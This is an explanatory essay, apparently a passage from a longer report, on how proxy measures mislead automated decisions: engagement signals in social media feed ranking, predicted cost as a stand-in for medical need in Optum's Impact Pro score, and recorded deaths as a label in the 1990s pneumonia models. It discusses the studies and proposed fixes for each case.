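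People can also engage more with a feed that gives them less value. A misleading headline gets extra clicks from people who then regret clicking. In 2012, YouTube stopped maximizing clicks alone and began to count watch time as well. Clicks fell at first, but more people kept coming back in the long run. Facebook ran a related test by weakening its filters against clickbait and other poor content for a random group of users. After a month, these users were slightly more active and saw about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. Platforms typically test a change for only a week or two before launching it, so they could easily mistake this kind of loss for a gain.

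### The Twitter audit

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. The final version appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025.

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension. It collected and hid the first ten tweets in each user's ranked timeline, while the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the opposing side. The chronological tweets reflect each user's own choice of accounts, so comparing the two sets shows what the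 ranking added.

The table gives the average difference in ratings between ranked and chronological tweets. The unit is the standard deviation of the chronological tweets' ratings, a measure of how much those ratings varied.

| Outcome | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
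| Hostility to the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so engagement had some use as a proxy. It did badly on politics, where the ranking favoured angry tweets that users said they wanted less than the ones they would have seen without it.

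Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline based on stated preferences by re-sorting each user's roughly twenty tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The top ten were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the tweets Twitter had ranked highest. However, nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility reduced hostility a great deal, and users did not see more from their own side. A real platform could choose from far more than twenty tweets, so it might find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome.

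The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more often Democrats, and the audit captured each timeline at only one moment. The audit does not show that ranking has a lasting effect on anyone's politics. Milli and colleagues point to experiments in which Guess and others switched Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between parties.

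In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined which kinds of engagement depart from people's values. They collected the feeds of 715 American X users in autumn 2024, used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values users said they held. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well (average correlation 0.30), but the posts that X's ranking promoted tended to go against them (−0.15). This mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study the promoted posts slightly matched Republicans' values.

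The posts that people liked and reposted fitted their values. For Democrats, the correlation was 0.25 for likes and 0.41 for reposts, but −0.07 for replies. Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. Epstein and colleagues therefore suggest a feedback loop in which people reply to posts they object to, and the ranking model learns to show them more such posts. The evidence is thin because replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement, which would be about 65 of the 961 actions they analysed. They also say the causal explanation still needs a test. People may also hold a value without wanting to read about it, as with a nurse who cares deeply about helping others but opens X for the football.

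### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The audits compare posts that already exist, but a ranking formula also influences what people write. Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its News Feed is the best-documented example, because Hagey and Horwitz (2021) drew on internal company memos in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*.

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour interaction between friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to lower well-being. The memos show that Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and staff feared that people would eventually leave.

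Facebook built a measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The reported point values did not distinguish kind comments from furious ones.

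Facebook's own tests showed that the change achieved much of its business purpose. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse. The company's researchers found that misinformation, abuse and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the new formula rewarded.

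Publishers and political parties adapted. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care struggled. One of his examples was a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 percent. Both had reasons to blame Facebook, since BuzzFeed was losing traffic and a party may prefer not to take responsibility for its own attacks. Facebook's surveys and its analysis of reshares are better evidence that the measure was failing, though they cannot show how much of the anger the measure caused.

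One of several fixes that staff proposed was to remove a boost for posts that people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. In early tests on health and civic posts, this reduced false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those subjects in spring 2020. According to an internal memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook was now judging a correction to its proxy by the effect on that proxy. In 2021, according to Cunningham and colleagues, it went further for political posts and removed all the weight it had given to predicted comments and shares.

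### Why platforms keep using engagement

The main argument for engagement signals is that people use ranked feeds more and keep coming back to them. Cunningham and colleagues report that users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. When researchers moved users to mostly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months. These were experiments, so the differences in use were caused by the feed and not by the kind of person who prefers it. Twitter's engineers also reported in *Ranking Tweets with TensorFlow* (TensorFlow Blog, 2019) that surveyed users were more satisfied with a ranked timeline.

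In experiments, switching users from ranked to chronological feeds raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram. But the ranked feeds also contained quality filters, so the results do not show the effect of ranking by predicted engagement alone.

Showing that particular weights are right is much harder. Staff at the workshop thought that actions that take effort, such as writing long comments and bookmarking, did the most to bring people back. But enthusiasm is a confounder, since keen users both comment more and return more, and only large, long experiments can remove it. Platforms can test only a few of the possible combinations of weights.

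Returning to a feed is also only a proxy for valuing it. People may come back out of habit, or because their friends are there, and still wish they spent the time differently.

Users can be asked about value more directly in surveys, but platforms can ask only a few users about a few posts. They therefore train models to predict the missing answers, and one platform said that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real ones. Platforms can choose at random whom to survey, while engagement data overrepresent the most active users. Stated preferences have their own biases, such as favoring one's own political side, as users did in the Twitter audit.

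### Ranking by other signals

Many platforms now combine engagement with quality scores. When YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy or sensational, people were watching 0.5 percent less three weeks later. By three months, watch time had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group.

Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that quality and engagement are often negatively correlated, although this is hard to measure from the posts in a feed. Suppose a post needs either high quality or high predicted engagement to appear. Any low-quality post in the feed must then have high predicted engagement, so the two will look negatively correlated there even if they are unrelated among all posts.

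Another approach is to favour posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. In 2020 Facebook's researchers found that comments supported by a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher quality than comments that only one side liked.

A team at Northwestern University (2026) compared three feeds over two months: one ranked by engagement, one chronological, and one that demoted very frequent posters and toxic posts while favouring constructive ones. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, as intended, without making the platform less enjoyable, which suggests that users did not miss the posts it demoted.

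Most large feeds still rank posts mainly by predicted engagement. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop also used surveys about individual posts, and X has kept adjusting its formula. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unofficial reading of the company's public code from December 2026, reports that the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 since August. The weight on a like had also risen, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty had become slightly smaller relative to likes. X had also added labels for posts that push people to reply, and a labelled post earns no points for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that this rule was in force, because one switch is missing from the public code. Even if it is in force, an insult that draws angry replies may keep its points if it contains no request for replies.

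## Health care costs as a measure of medical need

Many American hospitals choose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment will cost. Cost is used as a proxy for medical need, but it depends on how much care patients get as well as on how ill they are. Hospitals also record diagnoses and blood test results, so researchers have compared this proxy with other evidence of need in the same patients.

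The extra care comes from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to select patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used products, with access to its inputs, label and scores. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identifies the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group.

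The model takes a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and past costs, but not race. It is trained to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolment. The hospital assumed that the patients with the greatest need would benefit most.

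### Equal scores, unequal health

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They first checked the score's *calibration*, which is whether predicted and actual averages agree at each score. The score was well calibrated on costs for both groups. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 percent, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059. Checking the model only against costs, the label it was trained to predict, would have revealed no bias against Black patients.

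The result changed when the researchers compared patients' health. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and worse blood sugar control than White patients with the same score. Judging by earlier studies, the difference in blood sugar implied about 30 percent higher mortality.

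Differences in spending explain the mismatch. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. The gap was still $1,144 after adjusting for the specific illnesses. A simple average would have hidden this gap, because Black patients had far more illness (1.9 active conditions on average against 1.2) and so cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540). Black patients also received a different mix of care, with lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

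To measure the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the next pair was equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The 46.5 percent figure shows how large the gap in health was, but it does not predict what a better model would do, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which no model knows in advance. The simulation also moved only Black patients up, although some White patients below the cut-off were surely sicker than some above it.

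### Why accurate predictions of cost understate need

Medical need and access to care both affect cost, and poverty and race affect access. Even insured people may lack transport or be unable to leave work for an appointment. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to discrimination and distrust. They cite a trial in Oakland that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care.

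Suppose that Ann and Beth, two invented patients, have the same illnesses, and that treating either of them fully would cost $10,000 a year. Ann lives near a clinic and gets 90 percent of the care she needs. Beth works hourly shifts, has no car and gets 60 percent. If N is the cost of full treatment, a the share a patient receives and C the resulting bill, then

C = a × N.

Ann's bill is $9,000 and Beth's is $6,000. A perfect cost model predicts these amounts, so a programme with a cut-off of $9,000 admits Ann but not Beth. Beth would have to need $15,000 of care for her predicted bill to reach $9,000. At equal scores, then, patients with Beth's access to care are sicker than patients with Ann's, which is the pattern in the hospital's data.

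The model can do this without a field for race or access, because last year's bills reflect how much care each woman tends to get. Suppose it used only their diagnoses, and half the patients with those diagnoses had Ann's access to care and half had Beth's. It would predict $7,500 for both women, which would be wrong for each but would treat them equally. Better information about spending would make the predictions more accurate and the selection less fair, so a developer who chooses the model with the smallest error on costs may choose a more harmful one.

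### Three labels for the same patients

Developers could have chosen a different label. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, again without race. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. They then looked at the 3 percent of patients held out of training who scored highest on each model.

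| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted all three outcomes reasonably well. The patients selected by the model trained on conditions accounted for nearly as large a share of avoidable costs as those selected by the model trained on total costs, but almost twice as many of them were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues call this *label choice bias*, a difference between groups that arises from the outcome developers choose to predict. They test for it by comparing the Black share of two equally large high-risk groups, each selected by a model trained on a different label. If R and R′ are the two models'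 scores and t is the cut-off, they check whether P(Black | R > t) equals P(Black | R′ > t).

A hospital that wants to save money still has a reason to prefer total costs. If it switched to conditions, its top group would account for a share of costs about a quarter smaller. However, care management aims to prevent crises that end in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable costs are a better label for that purpose, and using them produced a top group that was 21 percent Black.

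### How much doctors corrected

UnitedHealth defended the algorithm by saying that the score is only one of many pieces of information and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient matters most, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The hospital's enrolment records show how much that knowledge changed the outcome.

Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated drawing the same number of patients at random from each score level, which gave 18.3 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they instead took the patients with the worst health at each level, as predicted by a model of chronic conditions, the share was 26.9 percent. Compared with the random draw, doctors therefore raised the Black share by about a tenth as much as the model could have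 at the same scores. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practices took part, so these figures don't isolate the doctors' judgment, and they come from a single hospital.

### Diagnoses also depend on access

After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. A new label can therefore change selection a great deal without a new method. But the analysis used counts of diagnosed conditions, and a diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor, so the improvement in unmet need could be smaller.

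*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) describes how this error arises when records treat untested patients as healthy. Let y be 1 if a patient has a disease and t be 1 if a doctor tests for it. The recorded label is then

ỹ = y × t,

which is 0 for every untested patient, however ill. Suppose 30 of every 100 people in two groups have diabetes, and doctors test 90 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other, regardless of who is ill. The records will show 27 cases in the first group and 18 in the second. A model trained on them will understate need in the second group, as a cost model does.

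This objection weakens the repair more than it weakens the original finding. If doctors miss more disease in Black patients, the true difference in health at equal scores was larger than the recorded difference of 4.8 versus 3.8 conditions.

The blood tests address part of the objection, because a high blood sugar reading counts whether or not a doctor has diagnosed diabetes. But only patients who came in for a test have results. Some of the difference in creatinine, a marker of kidney failure, may also not reflect worse disease. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) explain in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that formulas ignoring race tend to make Black patients' kidneys look worse than they are. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, as an example of a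 device whose accuracy varies between racial groups.

It is unclear how closely missed diagnoses follow disadvantage. *Unveiling the hidden burden* reports that about 30 percent of diabetes and high blood pressure cases and 36 percent of depression cases in England go undetected. *Estimating the burden of underdiagnosis within England* examined 11 conditions and found that underdiagnosis was not consistently concentrated in deprived areas. One possible reason is that underdiagnosis rises with age and people in deprived areas die younger. Neither paper's findings cover race or American hospitals, but the second paper's are a reason not to assume that underdiagnosis is always worst among the poorest patients.

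A survey that tests everyone it recruits avoids much of the problem. Coots and colleagues used data from a national health survey to create a diabetes label that combined a blood test with a question about past diagnoses. They note that if they had used only the question, the model could have understated risk in groups with less access to care.

### Whether adding race can repair the records

Another proposed fix keeps the label and adds race to the inputs, so that the same entry in a record can count differently for different groups. Many doctors and researchers want to remove race from medical formulas. They argue that using race presents a social category as a biological one and can lead to worse treatment. The argument for including race is strongest where the quality of records differs between groups.

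Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson tested this with family history of colorectal cancer in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024). A blank family history may mean that no relative had the disease, that the patient doesn't know, or that nobody asked. Among 77,836 adults in the southern United States, 5.9 percent of Black participants and 8.4 percent of White participants reported a family history, although Black participants had slightly higher cancer rates. A reported history was associated with 74 percent higher odds of cancer over the next ten years for White participants, but with no increase for Black participants.

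A race-blind model had to give family history the same weight for everyone. It predicted too little risk for Black participants and too much for White participants. The model that included race was better calibrated for both groups, and Black participants made up 74.4 percent of the half it rated at higher risk, up from 66.1 percent without race. It ranked individuals only slightly better, placing a person who developed cancer above one who did not 61.3 percent of the time, compared with 60.6 percent for the race-blind model.

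Zink and colleagues attribute much of the difference to underreporting, but missing reports probably explain little of it. If a family history raised everyone's risk by 74 percent, and a tenth of the Black participants who reported no history actually had one, the average risk among those who reported none would be 1.074 times that of people with no history. The apparent effect would fall only from 1.74 to 1.74 / 1.074 = 1.62. The study found 0.98, with a plausible range up to 1.29. Mistaken reports or differences in screening may also have contributed. The adjusted model predicts better whatever the cause, but it is weak evidence that poor records are the cause.

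The benefit of better calibration can also be small. In Coots and colleagues' diabetes example, adding race corrected large errors in predicted risk but did not change the screening advice for 94 percent of people. Most of the others were close to the cut-off, where screening brings little net gain, so the estimated overall benefit rose by 0.2 percent. For a sicker population, *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* keeps race in its model, on the grounds that removing it would understate an average Black patient's risk of a heart or circulatory event by about 3 percentage points.

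In kidney medicine, older formulas used race to estimate kidney function from creatinine, and critics said that they made Black patients look too healthy to qualify for specialist care or a transplant. Dropping race made the estimates for Black patients too low instead. According to Coots and colleagues, a newer formula avoids the choice between using race and leaving it out. It replaces race with a second blood marker, cystatin C, and is about right for both Black patients and others.

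Adding race would not have fixed the cost score. Zink and colleagues used race adjustment to correct an input, and they warn that it may fail when the label itself is biased. Impact Pro already predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so adding race would have corrected almost nothing. In a model that used only diagnoses, adding race could do harm because it could indicate poor access to care, which would lower the predicted costs of patients in Beth's position.

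### Cost-based scores since 2019

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on the day the study appeared in print, telling the company to show that the software did not discriminate or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." That was true, but the regulators objected to using predicted cost to judge who needed care.

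A rival firm, Milliman, instead tested its own cost models. Rode and Leida (2020) report the results in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*.

The firm compared Black and White patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people. Its models predict costs from diagnoses without using past costs, which should reduce the problem that Ann and Beth illustrate. Among patients with the top 3 percent of scores on one model, Black patients had 21.5 recorded chronic conditions and White patients had 21.7.

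The population may explain this result as well as the design does. In the age-matched sample, Black and White patients had almost the same number of recorded conditions, and Black patients cost about 7 percent more. The spending gap that biased the score in the 2019 study was therefore absent, at least when need is measured by recorded diagnoses. Rode and Leida had no blood tests to compare, and they acknowledge that their test misses undiagnosed conditions.

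Researchers still use the 2019 case to test ways of detecting a bad label. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, measured how hard it was for a neural network to learn the records of high-risk Black and White patients. The difficulty differed between the two groups when they defined high risk by predicted costs, but they found no detectable difference when they defined it by predicted chronic conditions. The method favours the label that makes the selected groups' records most alike, so a label that misses undiagnosed illness could still pass the test.

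Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, converted the commercial score into a prediction of the number of chronic conditions. They used the artificial patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the confidential ones. The average prediction was almost right, at 1.35 conditions against 1.36, but it was 0.78 too low for the sickest third of the records and too high for the rest. About half of the Black patients' records fell in that third, compared with a third of the White patients', so part of the racial gap arose because the score understated severe illness in everyone. Within the sickest third, it still understated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'.

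Modenesi and colleagues also trained one model on costs and another on conditions. The cost model overstated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, but the conditions model showed no such gap. If women use more care than men with the same number of conditions, a cost model will overstate their need for the same reason it understates Beth's. The records are artificial, so the gap may differ in real patients. In *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) want ethics committees and journals to catch bad labels earlier by making researchers justify the label before anyone compares error rates between groups.

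A 2024 federal regulation covers such software, including tools for predicting risk and allocating resources, as Fierce Healthcare reported. In June 2026, after a court struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity, the federal health department said that the core protections remained in effect (HHS, 2026). *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, the text in the Code of Federal Regulations, bans racial discrimination through these tools and requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race. The requirement to identify tools would cover Zink and colleagues' cancer model, which uses race to correct an underestimate of Black patients' risk. It may not cover a cost score that leaves race out, although the ban on discrimination still would.

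## Deaths under treatment as a measure of how ill patients are

Whether a patient dies depends on her treatment as well as her illness. Death can therefore mislead as a label for medical need, though it may look safer than cost because hospitals record deaths more reliably than need. Doctors give the most treatment to the patients who worry them most, so a model trained on deaths can rate a dangerous condition as harmless when doctors have treated it well. The best-known example comes from a 1990s project to find pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home.

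### The pneumonia models

Treating pneumonia at home is cheaper than in hospital, and usually more comfortable for patients with mild cases. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues compared eight ways of predicting which patients would survive, including logistic regression (a standard statistical method), a neural network and a program that learned if-then rules. The data covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals with pneumonia, of whom about 11 percent died. The team used 46 facts about each patient from the start of their stay, such as age, temperature and whether they had asthma.

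The researchers trained each model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. Among the 30 percent of test patients whom each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5 percent had died. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how the team tuned the rule-learning program. The project's clinicians wanted no more than about 1 percent of "low risk" patients to die, so the team penalized the program more heavily for calling a patient safe who then died than for the opposite mistake. With a penalty 30 times as large, the program labelled 1,521 test patients low risk, and 15 of them had died.

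These error rates apply only to hospital patients, because the data included no one treated at home. Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They could not test this with the records. A trial that sent patients home at random could have tested it, but the team considered such a trial unethical because it would have denied hospital care to some severely ill people.

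Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that a rule-learning program found a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. The pattern was real, but it didn't mean that these patients were less ill. Doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the program to admit only high-risk patients would have sent home people who badly needed to stay.

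The researchers caught the rule before anyone used it on patients. They assumed that the neural network, the most accurate model, had learned the same thing, and they knew ways to correct it. But they could not tell from its roughly 600 weights what else it had learned, so they chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could change its weight for asthma directly.

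Neither of the 1990s papers mentions the asthma rule, so the story rests on the later account, whose lead author had worked on the original project. Caruana and colleagues also trained a new model on the same 14,199 patients and found the pattern again. The explanation is harder to confirm, because the 46 facts do not include whether a patient went to intensive care. Caruana's slides *Transparent ML* (2017) add that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The benefit of arriving early could remain even if a hospital stopped giving these patients intensive care.

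### How good care hides a risk

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 pneumonia patients, of whom 100 have asthma. With ordinary care, 15 percent of the asthma patients would die, but they get intensive care, which cuts this to 5 percent. The other 900 get ordinary care, and 10 percent of them die.

| Patients | Deaths if all had ordinary care | Deaths in the records |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with asthma | 15 (15%) | 5 (5%) |
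| 900 without asthma | 90 (10%) | 90 (10%) |

The asthma patients have the lowest death rate in the records, although they would have the highest if everyone got the same care. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, which raises their death rate by 5 percentage points, but it also leads doctors to use intensive care, which lowers it by 10. The records show only the net effect, a 5-point reduction, so the death label reflects treatment as well as how ill patients are. If the hospital relied on a model trained on these records and moved the asthma patients to ordinary care, 10 more in every 100 would die. If it sent them home, even more could die.

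### Correct counts under the wrong conditions

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, uses the pneumonia case to define an easily overlooked error called *target specification bias*. It arises when the label does not match the quantity that decision makers have in mind, often because they want to know what would happen under counterfactual conditions. The hospitals had counted the deaths correctly, but doctors wanted to know how likely each patient would be to die if everyone received the same care.

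Tal distinguishes the error in the pneumonia case from more familiar ones. A clerk who records a death as a discharge makes a data error. A biopsy that misses a cancer produces a biased label. A hospital that uses cost to represent illness is measuring a different kind of quantity from the one it wants, and it can choose a better proxy. In the pneumonia case, the label and the target were both deaths, so using another column in the database would not have solved the problem.

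Correcting this kind of error can make a model less accurate by the usual test. If the hospital in the example changed its prediction for asthma patients from 5 to 15 percent, the new figure would be a better answer to the doctors' question, but the model would score worse on held-out records, where 5 percent of those patients died.

Tal's remedy, taken from the science of measurement, is for developers to report the accuracy of medical models as physicists report that of atomic clocks. Physicists define the second by the behaviour of an undisturbed caesium atom, a condition that no laboratory can create. They estimate how far each clock departs from this ideal and include that uncertainty in its stated accuracy. This is harder in medicine, because physicists can vary the conditions around a clock and measure the effect, but a hospital cannot withdraw intensive care from asthma patients to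 see how many die. Tal acknowledges that methods for such reporting in machine learning are still at an early stage.

"The same care" also needs a definition. It could mean equal care in hospital, but the pneumonia project was about whether to send patients home. For that decision, doctors need to know each patient's risk at home and how much admission would reduce it.

### Whether to edit the model

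Caruana and colleagues favour models that experts can read and correct. Theirs adds up a separate score for each fact about the patient:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + …

Here p is the predicted chance of death, b is a baseline and each f is a curve that the computer fits to the data. The full model also includes some scores for pairs of facts. An expert can look at each curve and redraw it. Being readable did not make the model less accurate. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a method whose workings are hard to read.

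They suggest repairing the model by setting the asthma score to zero or changing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. In the invented hospital, the records would give asthma a score of about −0.75 relative to other patients. Setting it to zero raises the predicted risk for asthma patients from 5 to 10 percent, which is still too low. The correct score is about +0.46, but it can't be learned from the records, so an expert has to supply it.

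The curves also revealed problems that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. In the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says the old neural network had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them.

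Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, object that editing does not fix the underlying problem. The model estimates a patient's chance of surviving with usual hospital care, but its users want to know her chance of surviving if they send her home. Changing the scores that look odd does not turn the first estimate into the second.

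This objection is strongest for errors that do not look odd. Suppose that 30 percent of patients who breathe very fast would die with ordinary care, that intensive care reduces this to 20 percent, and that 10 percent of other patients die. The model will correctly show that fast breathing raises risk, so an expert will probably leave the curve alone, but the curve will still understate the danger by 10 percentage points. Doctors respond to most signs of severe illness, so such errors could affect many of the curves.

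The case for editing is mainly practical. Hospitals have to work with the data they have, and an editor who removes the asthma rule prevents a known harm. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduces a tool that lets doctors redraw a model's curves and see how each change affects accuracy for different groups. A physician on the research team used it on a model of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in 26,564 children. The predicted risk dipped between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down, and so treated these children too late for the treatment to be included in the model's data. The physician flattened the dip in case it made feverish children look healthier than they were.

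This example also supports the objection, because the model's label was whether a child had been treated for sepsis, yet Wang and colleagues describe the temperature score as the risk of dying from sepsis. The model still predicts treatment after part of the curve is flattened, so a child whose sepsis every doctor missed would still count as a child without sepsis.

The alternative is to estimate the risk under each treatment that a doctor is considering. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call these estimates "predictions under interventions". Developers cannot produce them just by adding treatment to a model's inputs. A New Zealand model based on more than 400,000 people includes blood pressure medication. For one hypothetical woman, it predicts an 11 percent risk of cardiovascular disease within five years if she takes the medication and 8 percent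 if she does not. The medication is unlikely to cause the higher risk. Doctors probably prescribed it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk and which the model leaves out.

Randomized trials avoid this confounding, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. Estimates from ordinary records require similar patients who received each option. If every asthma patient went to intensive care, no statistical method could recover the 15 percent figure from that hospital's records alone. Cooper and colleagues planned to use a second dataset that included patients treated at home, which would have addressed the problem more directly than editing.

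The same error can affect models in current use. British doctors use QRISK3, which predicts a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, to help decide who should take statins. Its developers ignored statins that people started during those ten years. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that a person may get a low score because similar people later took statins, so the score does not show that she would be safe without them.

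### How a harmful model can stay accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model's predictions can remain accurate after a hospital starts using it, even if its use harms patients. In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those whom a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond best to it.

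An invented example shows what happens to the model's accuracy. A hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, of whom 60 survive six months whether or not they get radiotherapy. It has another 100 with fast-growing tumours, of whom 40 survive six months if they all get radiotherapy and 20 if none do.

| | Slow-growing: survive | Fast-growing: survive | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, when everyone is treated | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
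| After, when only slow-growing tumours are treated | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

The model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will do worse than other patients. When their treatment is withdrawn, twenty more people die within six months. This widens the gap in outcomes between the two groups, so the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this can occur. They assume that the model divides patients into two groups whose sizes stay the same, that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and that it now treats only one group. If the treatment goes to the group with the better outlook and makes neither group worse, the AUC cannot fall. The new policy is harmful if it takes treatment away from a group that benefits from it. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on the old records, so a better score before launch does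 not protect patients from a harmful policy.

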